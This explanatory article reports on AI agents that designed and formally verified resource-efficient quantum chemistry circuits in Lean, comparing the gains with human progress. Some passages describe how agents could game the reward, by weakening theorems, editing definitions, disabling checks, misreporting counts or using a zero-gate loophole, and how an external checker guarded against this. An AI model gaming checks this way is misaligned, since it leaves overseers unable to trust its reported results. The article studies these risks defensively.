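The circuit must estimate the energy of every state within 0.1 hartree of the ground state, with a root-mean-square error of at most 1 millihartree (mHa). Requiring this range stops a circuit from passing with the right answer built in. Chemists usually aim for an error of 1.6 mHa or less because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At body temperature, an error of 1 mHa in the height of a reaction barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly three.

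The range is wide enough to include the doublet, the quartet and the sextet. But an error tolerance of 1 mHa is too coarse to tell the doublet from the quartet, as Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge. They kept this tolerance because earlier estimates for the same model used it. Tightening it to 0.2 mHa would make the run five times as long.

### Writing the Hamiltonian as a sum of squares

*Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier algorithm, which starts by compressing the Hamiltonian. Describing the repulsion between electrons in 58 orbitals takes 58⁴, or about 11.3 million, numbers. Many are equal by symmetry, but about 1.5 million different ones remain, far too many for a circuit to load in every walk step.

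Low and colleagues replace them with a much shorter description. They mix the 58 original orbitals in different proportions to make 261 new ones. Each new orbital is a list of 58 numbers, called an orbital vector, that gives the share of each original orbital. The electrons' repulsion then becomes a sum of 126 squares, each of the form

½ (W + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₂₉n₂₉)²,

where n₁ is the number of electrons in the first of 29 mixed orbitals, n₂ the number in the second, and so on. The 261 vectors come in nine groups of 29, and each group serves 14 squares with different weights. That leaves 3,780 weights and about 15,000 angles that describe the vectors. The energy of single electrons, from their motion and their attraction to the nuclei, adds another 58 vectors.

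This compressed Hamiltonian is an approximation, and the 1 mHa error is measured against its energies rather than the original's. Low and colleagues tested the approximation by calculating the correlation energy (the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding each other) with both Hamiltonians, using a classical method called CCSD(T). For the P450 model, the results differed by 0.28 mHa.

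CCSD(T) is reliable only for states with many aligned spins, and the states that matter in chemistry often have fewer. Low and colleagues repeated the test with DMRG on a low-spin state of a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms. Their chosen compressed Hamiltonian was off by 8.4 mHa, though it had passed the CCSD(T) test with an error of only 0.004 mHa. They left open the question of a better test. The P450 figure could be too optimistic for the same reason. Any such error would affect the old and new circuits equally, because both use the same compressed Hamiltonian.

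The squares also make spectral amplification possible. The idea resembles completing the square in algebra. The expression x² − 4x + 7 equals (x − 2)² + 3, which can never be less than 3 because a square is never negative. Similarly, writing a Hamiltonian as squares plus a constant proves that no energy lies below the constant. Measured from that constant, the low energies are small positive numbers, which puts them at the flat end of the cosine, where phase estimation needs fewer steps.

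How much this helps depends on how close the constant is to the true energies. With Λ for the norm and G for the distance from the constant up to the highest energy that the circuit must measure, the effective norm is

λ_eff = √(G × (2Λ − G)).

For the baseline, Λ is 97.4 hartree and G is about 5.14, which gives 31.2. Low and colleagues find the constant with an ordinary computer. It is more than 4 hartree below the ground-state energy, which is thousands of times the permitted error for an estimate of that energy, but it is good enough for shortening the run.

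### Fifty-seven rotations for every term

The circuit has one qubit for each original orbital and spin, 116 in all, but the squares refer to mixed orbitals. Counting the electrons in a mixed orbital directly would involve all 58 qubits of one spin. So the circuit first rotates the orbitals until the mixed orbital coincides with a single original orbital, acts on that orbital's qubit, and then reverses the rotation.

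For example, suppose that there are three orbitals and the vector is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). A rotation that mixes only the last two orbitals can turn it into (0.6, 0.8, 0), since 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.8². A rotation of the first two then gives (1, 0, 0), which is entirely in the first orbital. Three orbitals need two of these steps, called Givens rotations, and 58 orbitals need 57.

Each walk step does the following:

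1. It prepares a superposition of all the squares and single-electron terms, with the right weights.
2. Within each square, it prepares a superposition of the 29 mixed orbitals and the constant W.
3. It looks up the 57 angles for the chosen vector.
4. It rotates the orbitals, acts on one qubit and rotates back.
5. It undoes the superposition within the square, reflects, and goes through the square again, because squaring an expression means applying it twice.

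The circuit needs the lookup because it performs rotations by addition. It keeps a small "phase-gradient" register in a state where adding a number k only shifts the phase, by an amount proportional to k. Adding an angle's binary digits to this register therefore rotates by that angle. The lookup first loads those digits into qubits, with the right angle for each branch of the superposition.

The published circuit holds all 57 angles at once, each with 15 binary digits. That takes 855 qubits, about three quarters of the circuit's 1,150.

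### From the published circuit to the baseline

The published circuit takes 51,510 walk steps of 9,535 Toffoli gates each. Its Q·T is 2.26 × 10¹², counting four T gates per Toffoli. Shirobokov and colleagues made several changes before comparing it with the agents' circuit.

One change increased the number of steps in the old circuit by 0.85%. Low and colleagues had estimated the computation needed for the ground-state energy only, and the change extends this to energies up to 0.1 hartree above it.

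Another change corrected a mismatch in the published estimate, which used the exact electron repulsion to calculate the single-electron part of the Hamiltonian but the compressed repulsion to calculate the squares. The distance G was therefore between energies of two slightly different Hamiltonians, and was about 0.6 hartree too large. Using one Hamiltonian throughout shortens the run by about 5%. Calculating the upper bound on the ground-state energy from a quartet state instead of a sextet removes a few hundred more steps.

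The angles also need only 13 digits each. They affect the vectors only through the sine and cosine of twice the angle, and reversing the sign of a whole vector doesn't change how many electrons are in the orbital. The signs can therefore be chosen so that every angle lies in the first quarter of a turn, where its first two digits are always 0. Dropping those digits, as Caesura and colleagues had suggested, saves 114 qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues also added 16 qubits for the phase-estimation register, which brought the total to 1,052.

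The largest change comes from *A denser planar surface code*, a 2026 paper by Low and others. The circuit loads the angles in three batches of 19, so the angle register needs 19 × 13 = 247 qubits instead of 741. Each pass through a square takes five lookups, three on the way in and two on the way back, because the last batch is still loaded when the circuit turns around. Other parts of the circuit use the angle qubits while they are idle, and the circuit recomputes some index registers instead of storing them. Together, these changes use more gates but less than half the qubits.

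| Version of the circuit | Logical qubits | Walk steps | T gates per step | Q·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Low and colleagues | 1,150 | 51,510 | 38,140 | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Extended to the energy range | 1,150 | 51,948 | 38,140 | 2.28 × 10¹² |
| One Hamiltonian, 13-digit angles, phase register included | 1,052 | about 49,060 | about 38,140 | 1.97 × 10¹² |
| Baseline, with the 2026 methods | 481 | about 49,060 | 46,068 | 1.09 × 10¹² |
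| Agents' circuit | 333 | 47,487 | about 27,600 | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The agents' circuit requires about 5.2 times less computation than the published one and 2.49 times less than the baseline. Only the 2.49-fold reduction is attributable to the agents, because people made all the improvements between the first row and the fourth.

This baseline is also much more reliable than the one for the 47-atom molecule, which reused a norm that was probably about twice as high as it should have been. Shirobokov and colleagues recalculated the circuit's resource requirements part by part and searched for the batch sizes that minimize Q·T. Three of them (Guang Hao Low, Nicholas Rubin and Ryan Babbush) also helped develop the algorithm being improved, so they knew where it could be made more efficient. The baseline even leaves out some small resource requirements that the agents' circuit has to include, such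 as those for approximating rotations when preparing the weights.

### Getting the angles without a lookup

A table lookup uses T gates because the index is in binary. To load the angles for vector number 200, the circuit has to check whether the index matches the binary pattern for 200, which takes AND operations. Because the index is in a superposition, the circuit has to go through every possible value. This takes roughly one AND per table entry, and the baseline repeats the whole lookup for every batch of angles.

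The agents' circuit decodes the index once into a one-hot register and keeps the result while it performs the rotations. In its simplest form, this register has one qubit for each vector, with the chosen vector's qubit set to 1 and all the others set to 0.

Getting a digit of an angle from this register needs no AND. Suppose there are four vectors, and the first digit of some angle is 1 for vectors A and C and 0 for B and D. The circuit adds the qubits for A and C, keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. Exactly one of those qubits is 1 if the chosen vector is A or C, and both are 0 if it is B or D, so the result equals the digit. This addition uses only CNOT gates, which are Clifford gates that flip one qubit when another is 1.

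The drawback is that a register with one qubit per vector would need 290 qubits, more than the 247 that the baseline uses to hold angles. The register has to cover the 261 vectors for the squares and half of the 58 for single electrons. The circuit goes through each square twice, so it can handle the other half the second time.

The agents' circuit avoids this by having two vectors share each qubit, which reduces the register to 145 qubits. One additional qubit, s, records which vector of the chosen pair to use.

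Sharing makes it harder to get the right digit. The circuit now has to use s to choose between two vectors, and it also has to take account of a control qubit, q, which determines whether the rotation happens at all. Doing these one after the other would take two ANDs per digit. The circuit needs only one, because it calculates each digit as

(α ⊕ M₁)(β ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀₁, where β = q × s and α = q ⊕ β.

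The symbol ⊕ means addition that records only whether the total is odd (1) or even (0), so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Multiplying two binary digits is the same as an AND. M₀ is the ⊕ sum of the one-hot qubits whose first vector has a 1 in this digit. M₁ is the same sum for the second vector, and M₀₁ is the sum for qubits whose vectors both have a 1 in this digit. Computing all three sums takes only CNOT gates.

As an example, take a pair whose first vector has the angle 5 (101 in binary) and whose second has the angle 3 (011). If the circuit has chosen this pair, its qubit is 1 and all others are 0, so M₀ is just the first vector's digit and M₁ the second's. With the rotation switched on (q = 1), the formula gives:

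| Digit | M₀ | M₁ | M₀₁ | Result if s = 0 | Result if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Read from top to bottom, the digits are 101 for s = 0, which is the angle 5, and 011 for s = 1, which is the angle 3. For the twos digit with s = 1, β = 1 × 1 = 1 and α = 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the result is (0 ⊕ 1)(1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 0 = 1 × 1 = 1.

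Without M₀₁, the formula gives the wrong ones digit when s = 1. The product is (0 ⊕ 1)(1 ⊕ 1) = 1 × 0 = 0, and adding M₀₁ = 1 corrects it to 1. If the rotation is switched off, α and β are both 0 and the formula reduces to M₁M₀ ⊕ M₀₁. These two terms are always equal because at most one one-hot qubit is set, so their XOR is 0 and the circuit adds nothing.

For a 13-digit angle, this takes 14 ANDs instead of 26, including one to calculate β. The baseline already uses 13 ANDs to control each rotation, so the new way of supplying the angles adds only one per rotation.

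Building the one-hot register takes 296 T gates. With it, the rotations and their angles take 11,818 T gates each time the circuit goes through a square, compared with 18,844 in the baseline. The circuit also no longer needs the 247-qubit angle register, which accounts for most of the qubits it saves.

### An idea that people had considered and set aside

According to Shirobokov and colleagues, Caesura's team had already tried one-hot encoding and found it slightly worse than a lookup because it needs more qubits. They suggested mixing one-hot and binary encodings instead.

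The agents' circuit mixes one-hot and binary encoding in this way. The 145 one-hot qubits identify the pair that contains the vector, and the bit s selects a vector from that pair. To prepare the weights within a square, the circuit uses 126 one-hot qubits to identify the square and a 5-bit binary number to identify the mixed orbital. A lookup of the weights then takes 390 T gates, compared with 1,968 in the baseline.

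People came up with the general idea, and the agents found a version that works. That took some care, because a difference of a few dozen qubits determines whether the encoding is an improvement. For example, the two one-hot registers would need 271 qubits together, but the circuit never has more than 160 qubits of shared workspace, so it has to build one register, use it and clear it before building the other.

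### Replacing swaps with a sign

The agents also found a smaller saving in how the circuit handles spin. Each of the 58 orbitals has one qubit for an electron with spin up and one for spin down. The baseline performs its rotations only on the spin-up qubits. To act on spin-down electrons, it swaps the two sets of qubits, performs the rotations and swaps back. A control qubit in superposition determines whether the swap happens, so the rotations apply to both spins. Each walk step has four blocks of 58 controlled swaps, which take 928 T gates in total.

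The new circuit uses the fact that swapping two qubits only reverses the sign of one part of their state. Any state of two qubits is a combination of 00, 11, 01 + 10 and 01 − 10. A swap leaves the first two unchanged, and it leaves 01 + 10 unchanged because it only exchanges the two terms. It turns 01 − 10 into 10 − 01, which is the same state with its sign reversed.

Swapping all 58 pairs therefore reverses the overall sign once for every pair in the state 01 − 10. An even number of reversals cancels out, so the circuit only has to compute whether the number of such pairs is odd and, if it is, apply a single controlled sign flip.

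Finding this out takes 58 Toffoli gates, or 232 T gates, the same number as one block of swaps, so the trick saves gates only if the answer is used for more than one block. The circuit can use it for two, because between one pass through a square and the next it swaps back and then swaps again without touching the molecule's qubits in between. This halves the total to 464 T gates per step.

### Where the factor of 2.49 comes from

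The T gates in one walk step compare as follows. The figures for the new circuit apply to 45,440 of its 47,487 steps.

| Part of the walk step | Baseline | Agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the weights of the squares and single-electron terms | 1,032 | 598 |
| Preparing the weights within a square | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Supplying the angles and rotating the orbitals | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Switching between spin up and spin down | 928 | 464 |
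| Decoding the indices | 264 | 440 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

The two uses of one-hot registers account for 96% of the reduction. The spin trick contributes about 2.5%, and index decoding becomes slightly more expensive. (Reflections and the control of phase estimation add 268 T gates to each step of the baseline, which is why its full figure is 46,068.)

The remaining 2,047 steps of the new circuit, at the end of the run, need more T gates because fewer qubits are free to use as workspace. Phase estimation uses a 16-qubit register, but the circuit prepares those qubits in stages and can use each one as workspace until it is needed. For most of the run it borrows 11 of them, which gives it 160 qubits of workspace instead of 149. The last 127 steps have none to borrow and take 37,642 T gates each, compared with an average of about 27,600 over the whole run.

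The 333 qubits consist of 116 for the molecule, 16 for phase estimation, 11 for the phase-gradient register, 41 for preparing the weights and 149 for the shared workspace.

The factor of 2.49 is the product of 1.67 from fewer T gates per step, 1.44 from fewer qubits and 1.03 from fewer walk steps. Almost all of the last factor comes from better knowledge of the molecule. The number of steps has to be large enough for the highest energy in a range that starts at the ground-state energy. That energy is unknown, so the circuit has to rely on an upper bound. The baseline uses a simple approximation to the quartet state. For the new circuit, Shirobokov and colleagues use a more detailed approximation, which combines 3,000 arrangements of the electrons and has an energy 0.31 hartree lower. This reduces G from about 5.14 to 4.835 hartree and the effective norm from 31.2 to 30.3.

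With the same bound, the old circuit would also need 3% fewer steps, so the improvement in the circuit itself is closer to a factor of 2.4. This correction is small compared with the one for the 47-atom molecule.

The number of steps barely changed because the agents weren't allowed to change the compressed Hamiltonian. Shirobokov and colleagues fixed it to keep improvements to the circuit separate from improvements to the compression, which an ordinary computer does in advance. They point out that this also rules out the kind of change behind many of the recent gains on such problems. A better compression could reduce the number of steps by lowering the norm.

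The rotations now account for 86% of the T gates in each step. Hardly any of those gates are used to find the angles, so another large saving per step would have to come from doing the rotations themselves with fewer T gates.

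## How were the circuits found, and what do the proofs guarantee?

Many AI systems that search for better algorithms run each candidate, score it and build on the best ones. That isn't possible with the two chemistry circuits, because no existing quantum computer is large enough to run them and ordinary computers can't simulate them. The new P450 circuit uses 333 qubits. Storing the amplitudes of just 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes of memory, and every extra qubit doubles that.

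Testing would be difficult even on a large enough quantum computer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that measuring a quantum program partway through generally changes its state, and that nobody can copy an unknown state to examine it later. Some methods can reconstruct what a quantum operation does, but they need many measurements, and others report only average behaviour.

Testing a smaller version of the circuit, with perhaps three particles instead of 234, would catch some mistakes but could easily miss a flaw that is very small or appears only at full size. Very small flaws matter because the 47-atom simulation must keep its total error below 0.01 over 3.3 million steps. If the errors add up, each step can contribute only about three billionths.

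Testing worked at first for the arcsin routine because the agents used only gates that keep each input as a single string of zeros and ones, with at most a change of sign. An ordinary computer can simulate a circuit made of these gates and check it within seconds. Proofs then allowed the agents to use other gates, which reduced the resources needed by a further 11%.

### A specification with blanks

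For each problem, the researchers wrote a Lean specification that defines the Hamiltonian, what a circuit must do and how to count the resources it uses. The agents fill in the number of ancillas, the circuit, its claimed resource count, and separate proofs that the circuit and the count are correct.

The correctness theorem for the 47-atom molecule covers every starting state ψ. The ideal result is e^(−iHt)ψ with all the ancillas back at 0. The circuit's output, treated as a list of amplitudes, is within a distance of 0.01 of the ideal one, ignoring an overall phase that no measurement can detect. The probability of any measurement result therefore differs from the ideal by at most one percentage point.

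The proof that a circuit is correct and the proof of its gate count must be about the same circuit. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a SWAP gate, which exchanges two qubits and can be built from three CNOT gates. An agent could prove that its circuit swaps the qubits, then "prove" the count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which has nothing to do with the circuit. It could also declare a subroutine that needs many gates to be a single basic gate. Google's library prevents both by allowing only nine kinds of gate and counting them in the circuit itself.

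The library uses quantum Hoare logic to get from individual gates to a statement about a whole program. A statement in this logic consists of a condition on the starting state, a program, and a condition on the final state. Each condition holds with some probability between 0 and 1, instead of being either true or false as in ordinary programming. The statement means that the final condition is at least as likely to hold after the program as the starting condition was before it.

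Proofs in this logic work backwards from a program's final condition to the matching starting condition. For example, a program might consist of a single Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into the equal superposition |0⟩ + |1⟩ and turns that superposition back into 0. If the final condition is "the qubit is 0", the starting condition is "the qubit is in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩". A qubit that starts in this superposition meets the starting condition with probability 1, while a qubit that starts at 0 meets it with probability one half, which is also the chance of finding 0 after the gate. Applying such rules from the last operation to the first gives the starting condition for a longer program.

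Shirobokov and colleagues proved in Lean that these backward rules always match what a program does. Readers therefore don't have to trust the rules themselves, but they do have to trust the definitions of the gates and of measurement.

### A checker outside the agents' reach

An agent rewarded for reducing a circuit's resource use could cheat by weakening the theorem, changing a definition that the theorem depends on, adding a convenient axiom, switching off a check on its own machine or misreporting the resource use. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so a message there that a proof had passed was not enough to show that it had.

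A separate program therefore replayed every submission in a clean environment and compared it with a frozen copy of the specification. A submission passed only if it met three conditions:

1. The theorems, and every definition they depend on, match the specification.
2. The proofs have no blanks left and use only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The cost in the proved theorem works out to the number that the team claimed.

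This meant that researchers didn't have to read the agents' proofs, and that one team could safely build on another's work.

### Wikis and conferences

Each researcher chose how to set up their agents. Some used a single agent, and others used a hierarchy in which different agents designed subroutines, analysed errors and wrote Lean proofs. All the large runs used a model called Gemini 4 Carbon. The agents could run simulations and numerical optimizations to look for promising ideas, but only a proof counted as a result. The researchers gave the agents general instructions to reduce the computing resources the circuits needed, but offered no ideas for the specific problem and didn't steer the research while it was under way.

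The teams shared their work through a wiki. For each problem, it stored the best verified circuit so far, which a new team could use as its starting point. It also stored reusable pieces of Lean proof and notes that labelled ideas as verified, promising or dead ends. A new circuit was normally added only if it used at least 5% fewer resources than the last one, so that teams didn't spend time adapting to tiny updates. For problems that already had good solutions, a smaller reduction was enough if the new Lean code was also at least 20% shorter. Shorter code mattered because the files grew large over time and agents can only read a limited amount of text at once.

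The notes on dead ends were also useful. In the fusion problem, one team proved that a shortcut fails, which stopped two proposals from other teams.

Every four hours, the teams also met on a shared forum, which the paper calls a conference. Agents asked questions, criticized each other's claims and proposed ideas for other teams to try. The rules encouraged them to reply to each other directly instead of posting status reports. Claims posted there did not count until a team had proved them.

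### How much did sharing help?

Seven teams worked on the 47-atom molecule. After Team 1's initial run, the record passed from one team to another eight times, and the final circuit combines techniques from three teams. At a conference, Team 1 proposed copying the particles' coordinates, the change behind the 34% drop. Team 2 refined the proposal and proved that it works. The new way of computing 1/r came from a similar exchange.

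To estimate how much such exchanges contributed, Shirobokov and colleagues classified each verified gain by the source of its new idea. They included only gains made after both the wiki and the conferences were in use. Other teams' ideas accounted for 63% of the gain for P450 and 13% for the fusion problem. On average across the three scientific problems, 61% of the gain came from within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. These figures imply that about 40% of the gain for the 47-atom molecule came from other teams.

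The shares are on a logarithmic scale because successive reductions multiply. Halving a number twice counts as two equal contributions, even though the first halving removes twice as much. On this scale, the 34% drop makes up about a fifth of the 8.22-fold reduction and nearly a third of the roughly 3.9-fold part due to the agents.

These percentages depend on judgement, since a single proof often combines a team's own work with ideas from the wiki and a conference, and the researchers acknowledge that credit is often hard to separate. The percentages also don't measure how much sharing improved the results. Measuring that would have required running isolated teams on the same problems with the same computing resources, and the researchers report no such comparison. A team that borrowed an idea might have found it alone a few hours later, or might never have found it. The paper fairly describes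 its best circuits as having "emerged from collaboration", but that isn't evidence that seven isolated teams would have done worse.

### What the proofs cover

The theorems for the two chemistry circuits guarantee the following:

| | 47-atom molecule | P450 Compound I |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Evolve the molecule for one femtosecond | Estimate the energy of an eigenstate |
| Must work for | Every starting state | Every eigenstate within 0.1 hartree of the ground state |
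| Permitted error | 0.01 | 1 mHa (root mean square) |
| Logical qubits | 6,033 | 333 |
| T gates | 100,444,225,133 | 1,310,839,337 |

The proofs apply to the circuit after every Toffoli gate is broken down into simpler gates. The permitted error therefore includes the small inaccuracies from approximating arbitrary rotations with T gates and Clifford gates. In the P450 circuit, for example, these inaccuracies shift the Hamiltonian by at most 0.0004 mHa, and the proof adds this to the phase estimation error. Lean also checked the upper bound on the ground-state energy that determines the number of walk steps.

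These guarantees are much stronger than what testing could provide, because a test covers only the inputs tried. The theorem for the 47-atom molecule covers every possible state of 5,616 qubits.

### How a circuit with no gates could have passed

A proof is only as useful as the specification, and the P450 problem is a good example of how a reasonable-looking specification can go wrong. The calculation ends by measuring a register of b qubits. A formula then turns the result, a whole number y, into an energy:

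energy = E₀ₓ + s × |cos(πy/2ᵇ)|.

The designer chooses the constants E₀ₓ and s along with the circuit. In an honest design, they undo the shift and scaling of the block encoding.

If the specification had asked only for the ground-state energy to within 1 mHa, the agent could have set s to 0 and E₀ₓ to that energy. The formula would then have given the right answer whatever the register contained, so a circuit with no gates would have passed. Unless the specification also demanded an explicit number, the agent might not even have had to calculate the energy, because Lean accepts definitions without digits, such as "the lowest eigenvalue of H".

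The researchers prevented this by requiring the same circuit and the same constants to work across a range of energies. For every eigenstate up to 100 mHa above the ground state, the estimate must be within 1 mHa of its true energy. For eigenstates above this range, the estimate must not fall more than 1 mHa below the top of the range.

A circuit that ignores the molecule gives the same estimate for every state. To pass, this estimate would have to be within 1 mHa of both the bottom and the top of the range. This is possible only if the range is at most 2 mHa wide, but it is 100 mHa wide. Random answers don't help, because the limits apply to the root-mean-square error.

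The researchers found some loopholes only during the runs, including ways to lower the resource count without improving the circuit, and they and the agents revised the specifications to close them. The checker can't catch this kind of flaw, because a proof that exploits a loophole is still a valid proof for the specification as written. Shirobokov and colleagues write that people need to review only the specification, but that review is hard, and their own first specifications weren't always right.

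### What people still have to judge

The specification also includes a model of the molecule, and Lean can't check whether that model is good. If someone had entered the wrong width for the box around the 47-atom molecule, the agents could still have proved their theorems, but the theorems would have described a molecule in a box of the wrong size. The researchers chose some of the inputs themselves. For instance, the earlier paper on this molecule doesn't state the masses of the nuclei, so they used standard isotope masses.

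For P450, the theorem applies to the compressed Hamiltonian. A numerical test, which is not part of the proof, measures how close that Hamiltonian is to the original.

People also chose to measure circuits by the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, and to leave out the preparation of the starting state. Lean can prove both counts for a circuit, but not that their product is the right measure for a real machine.

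Choosing the baseline also takes judgement, and the probable unit error for the 47-atom molecule arose in that choice. Writing a Lean specification for the old circuit too, and proving the resources it needs for the same box, would probably have exposed the error.

### How the specifications limited the savings

To match the baseline, the specification requires the circuit for the 47-atom molecule to be correct even on impossible states, such as two electrons with the same spin in the same place. The agents therefore can't find improvements that are correct only on possible states.

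The fusion problem suggests how much computation this requirement might add. Its specification covers only states that obey the exchange rule for electrons, which allows at most two electrons, with opposite spins, on any grid point. The agents proved this limit in Lean and used it to design a circuit that handles up to two electrons on a point correctly but can be wrong for three or more. This design and a change in how the circuit represents positions together reduced the number of walk steps by a factor of 12.8, while each step took 1.42 times as much computation.

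It isn't clear that the same trick would work as well for the 47-atom molecule, whose nuclei move and whose Hamiltonian is written differently. The agents had no chance to try it. A specification restricted to physical states would be closer to what chemists need, and might allow a circuit that uses fewer resources.

The P450 specification fixed the compressed Hamiltonian, so the agents working on that problem couldn't look for a better compression.

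### Three million angles that nobody has computed

The circuit for the 47-atom molecule is still an incomplete list of instructions, because nobody has computed the angles for the 3,326,848 adjustable rotations that accompany its walk steps.

The proof shows that suitable rotations exist, without listing them. A quantum computer can't perform an arbitrary rotation directly, so each one has to be approximated by a sequence of T gates and Clifford gates. The proof also shows that accurate enough sequences exist and gives an upper bound on their length. This is why Lean can certify the error and the number of T gates even though nobody knows which gates the sequences contain.

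Before anyone could run the circuit, an ordinary computer would have to find its angles. Known algorithms can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, but nobody has done it for a circuit this long. Nobody has found the baseline's angles either, and doing so would take even more work because the baseline has more steps. The missing angles therefore don't affect the comparison between the two circuits.

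### What a Lean proof does and doesn't establish

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined how far people can rely on Lean proofs that an AI system has translated from written ones. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but its acceptance did not show that the written proof was correct.

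Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. They argue that the Lean proof establishes the final theorem but not each step of the written argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

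This criticism applies to only part of Google's work. The agents wrote their proofs directly in Lean, and the qubit and gate counts come from the theorems, so the counts don't depend on a translation. But the descriptions of how the circuits work are the researchers' interpretation of what the agents produced, and a mistake in them would leave the counts unchanged. A mismatch between the Lean specification and the problem described in the paper would be more serious, because the theorem would then be about a different problem.

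Zhang and colleagues measured how much someone would have to read to rule that out for nine quantum algorithms that AI agents had proved in their own Lean framework. The Lean code for an attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, has about 193,000 lines. A reviewer who already trusts the shared framework has to read about 830 of them (0.43%), while one who trusts only Lean and its standard mathematics library has to read about 4,400 (2.29%). That is manageable for a specialist, though Zhang and colleagues note that the number of lines doesn't measure how hard they are to understand.

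### Other libraries for quantum programs

Google's library is one of several. *Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2026) presents another, built with AI assistance, for quantum information theory, the mathematics of how quantum states store and transmit information. Ren and colleagues used AI agents, under human supervision, to formalize a quantum Hoare logic in Lean and verify eleven programs. One of these programs repeats an operation until a measurement shows it has worked. The proof guarantees that the program succeeds within N attempts with a probability of at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is more than 99.9% for five attempts.

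According to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the *QEDIA* library proves that programs are correct but doesn't prove limits on the resources they use. Two older tools, Qbricks and SQIR, can prove both correctness and resource limits for the same circuit, and researchers have used SQIR to certify a complete version of Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, including a limit on its gate count. These projects mostly verified known algorithms, whereas Google's agents used the proofs to decide which new circuits to keep.

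### Has anyone else checked the code?

Google has released its library, the specifications and the verified circuits on GitHub. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent review of them.

Rerunning the checker would be easy but is unlikely to reveal a problem. A more useful review would compare the specifications line by line with the problems they are meant to describe, including the Hamiltonians, the permitted errors and the rules for counting gates. It would also recalculate the baselines, since an error in them can change the size of a saving without affecting any of the proofs.

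## How do these savings compare with earlier ones by people and by other AI systems?

People had been reducing the resources that such circuits need for almost ten years before AI systems began to do so. Accounts usually start with *Elucidating reaction mechanisms on quantum computers* (2017), in which Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues estimated the resources needed to calculate the energy of FeMoco. This cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms is the active part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories need high temperatures and pressures to do the same, so chemists would like to know how the enzyme does it.

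Reiher's circuit divided the simulation into very short time steps and applied the terms of the Hamiltonian one after another in each step. For a model with 54 orbitals and an error of 1 millihartree (mHa), it needed only 111 logical qubits, 108 of which represented the electrons, but about 10¹⁴ T gates.

Four years later, Lee, Berry and colleagues (2021) published *Even More Efficient Quantum Computations of Chemistry Through Tensor Hypercontraction*. They used walk steps instead of time slices, as several groups had by then, and found a much shorter way to write the repulsion between electrons:

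repulsion ≈ sum of ζ_μν × n_μ × n_ν over all pairs of mixed orbitals μ and ν.

Here n_μ is the number of electrons in mixed orbital μ, and ζ_μν is the strength of the repulsion between mixed orbitals μ and ν. For a molecule with 58 orbitals and, say, 300 mixed ones, this takes 58 numbers for each mixed orbital and one for each pair, or about 63,000 in total instead of 1.5 million.

This circuit needed about 5.3 billion Toffoli gates, or 21 billion T gates, so the number of T gates fell by a factor of nearly 5,000. However, the number of qubits rose from 111 to about 2,140. The product of the two, Q·T, fell from about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ to 4.5 × 10¹³, a factor of about 240. That is still a factor of about 4 per year, but people achieved it by using more qubits to reduce the number of gates.

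### A hundredfold fall for P450

Goings and colleagues applied the same method to the P450 model in 2022. Here are the main estimates for that model since then, with each Toffoli gate counted as four T gates:

| Date | Estimate | Logical qubits | T gates | Q·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Goings and colleagues | about 1,430 | about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Early 2025 | Low and colleagues | 1,150 | 1.96 × 10⁹ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
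| May 2026 | Baseline, using methods published by then | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| November 2026 | Agents' circuit | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

Q·T has fallen about a hundredfold in less than five years. People account for a factor of about 41 and the agents for 2.49.

From early 2022 to early 2025, the figure fell by a factor of about 20, which averages 2.7 per year. Including the methods of 2026 brings the average down to about 2.4. The agents' 2.49 is therefore about what people had been achieving in an average year. (Four estimates are a thin basis for a rate, and progress came in jumps. But an average of 2 or 3 per year would lead to the same conclusion.)

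The P450 result looks rather ordinary in this comparison, which isn't quite fair to the agents because they, unlike people, couldn't change the Hamiltonian.

### Better Hamiltonians and better circuits

Most of the human progress on P450 came from lowering the norm, which reduces the number of walk steps. The 2022 version had a norm of about 390 hartree and takes about 610,000 steps at an error of 1 mHa. The 2025 algorithm takes about 50,000. A better way of writing the Hamiltonian lowered the norm to about 97 hartree, which reduced the steps by a factor of about 4. Spectral amplification, which makes low energies easier to tell apart, reduced them by another factor of about 3.

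Caesura and colleagues found a different way to lower the norm, also in 2025. The model of P450 always has 63 electrons, so any term multiplied by (number of electrons − 63) is zero for every state the model can be in. They could add such terms without changing the results, and chose them to make the norm as small as possible.

Because Shirobokov and colleagues fixed the Hamiltonian, it makes sense to compare only what was left for the agents to improve, which is the number of qubits multiplied by the T gates in one step:

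| Circuit | Qubits × T gates per step | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 7.3 × 10⁷ | |
| 2025 | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 1.7 |
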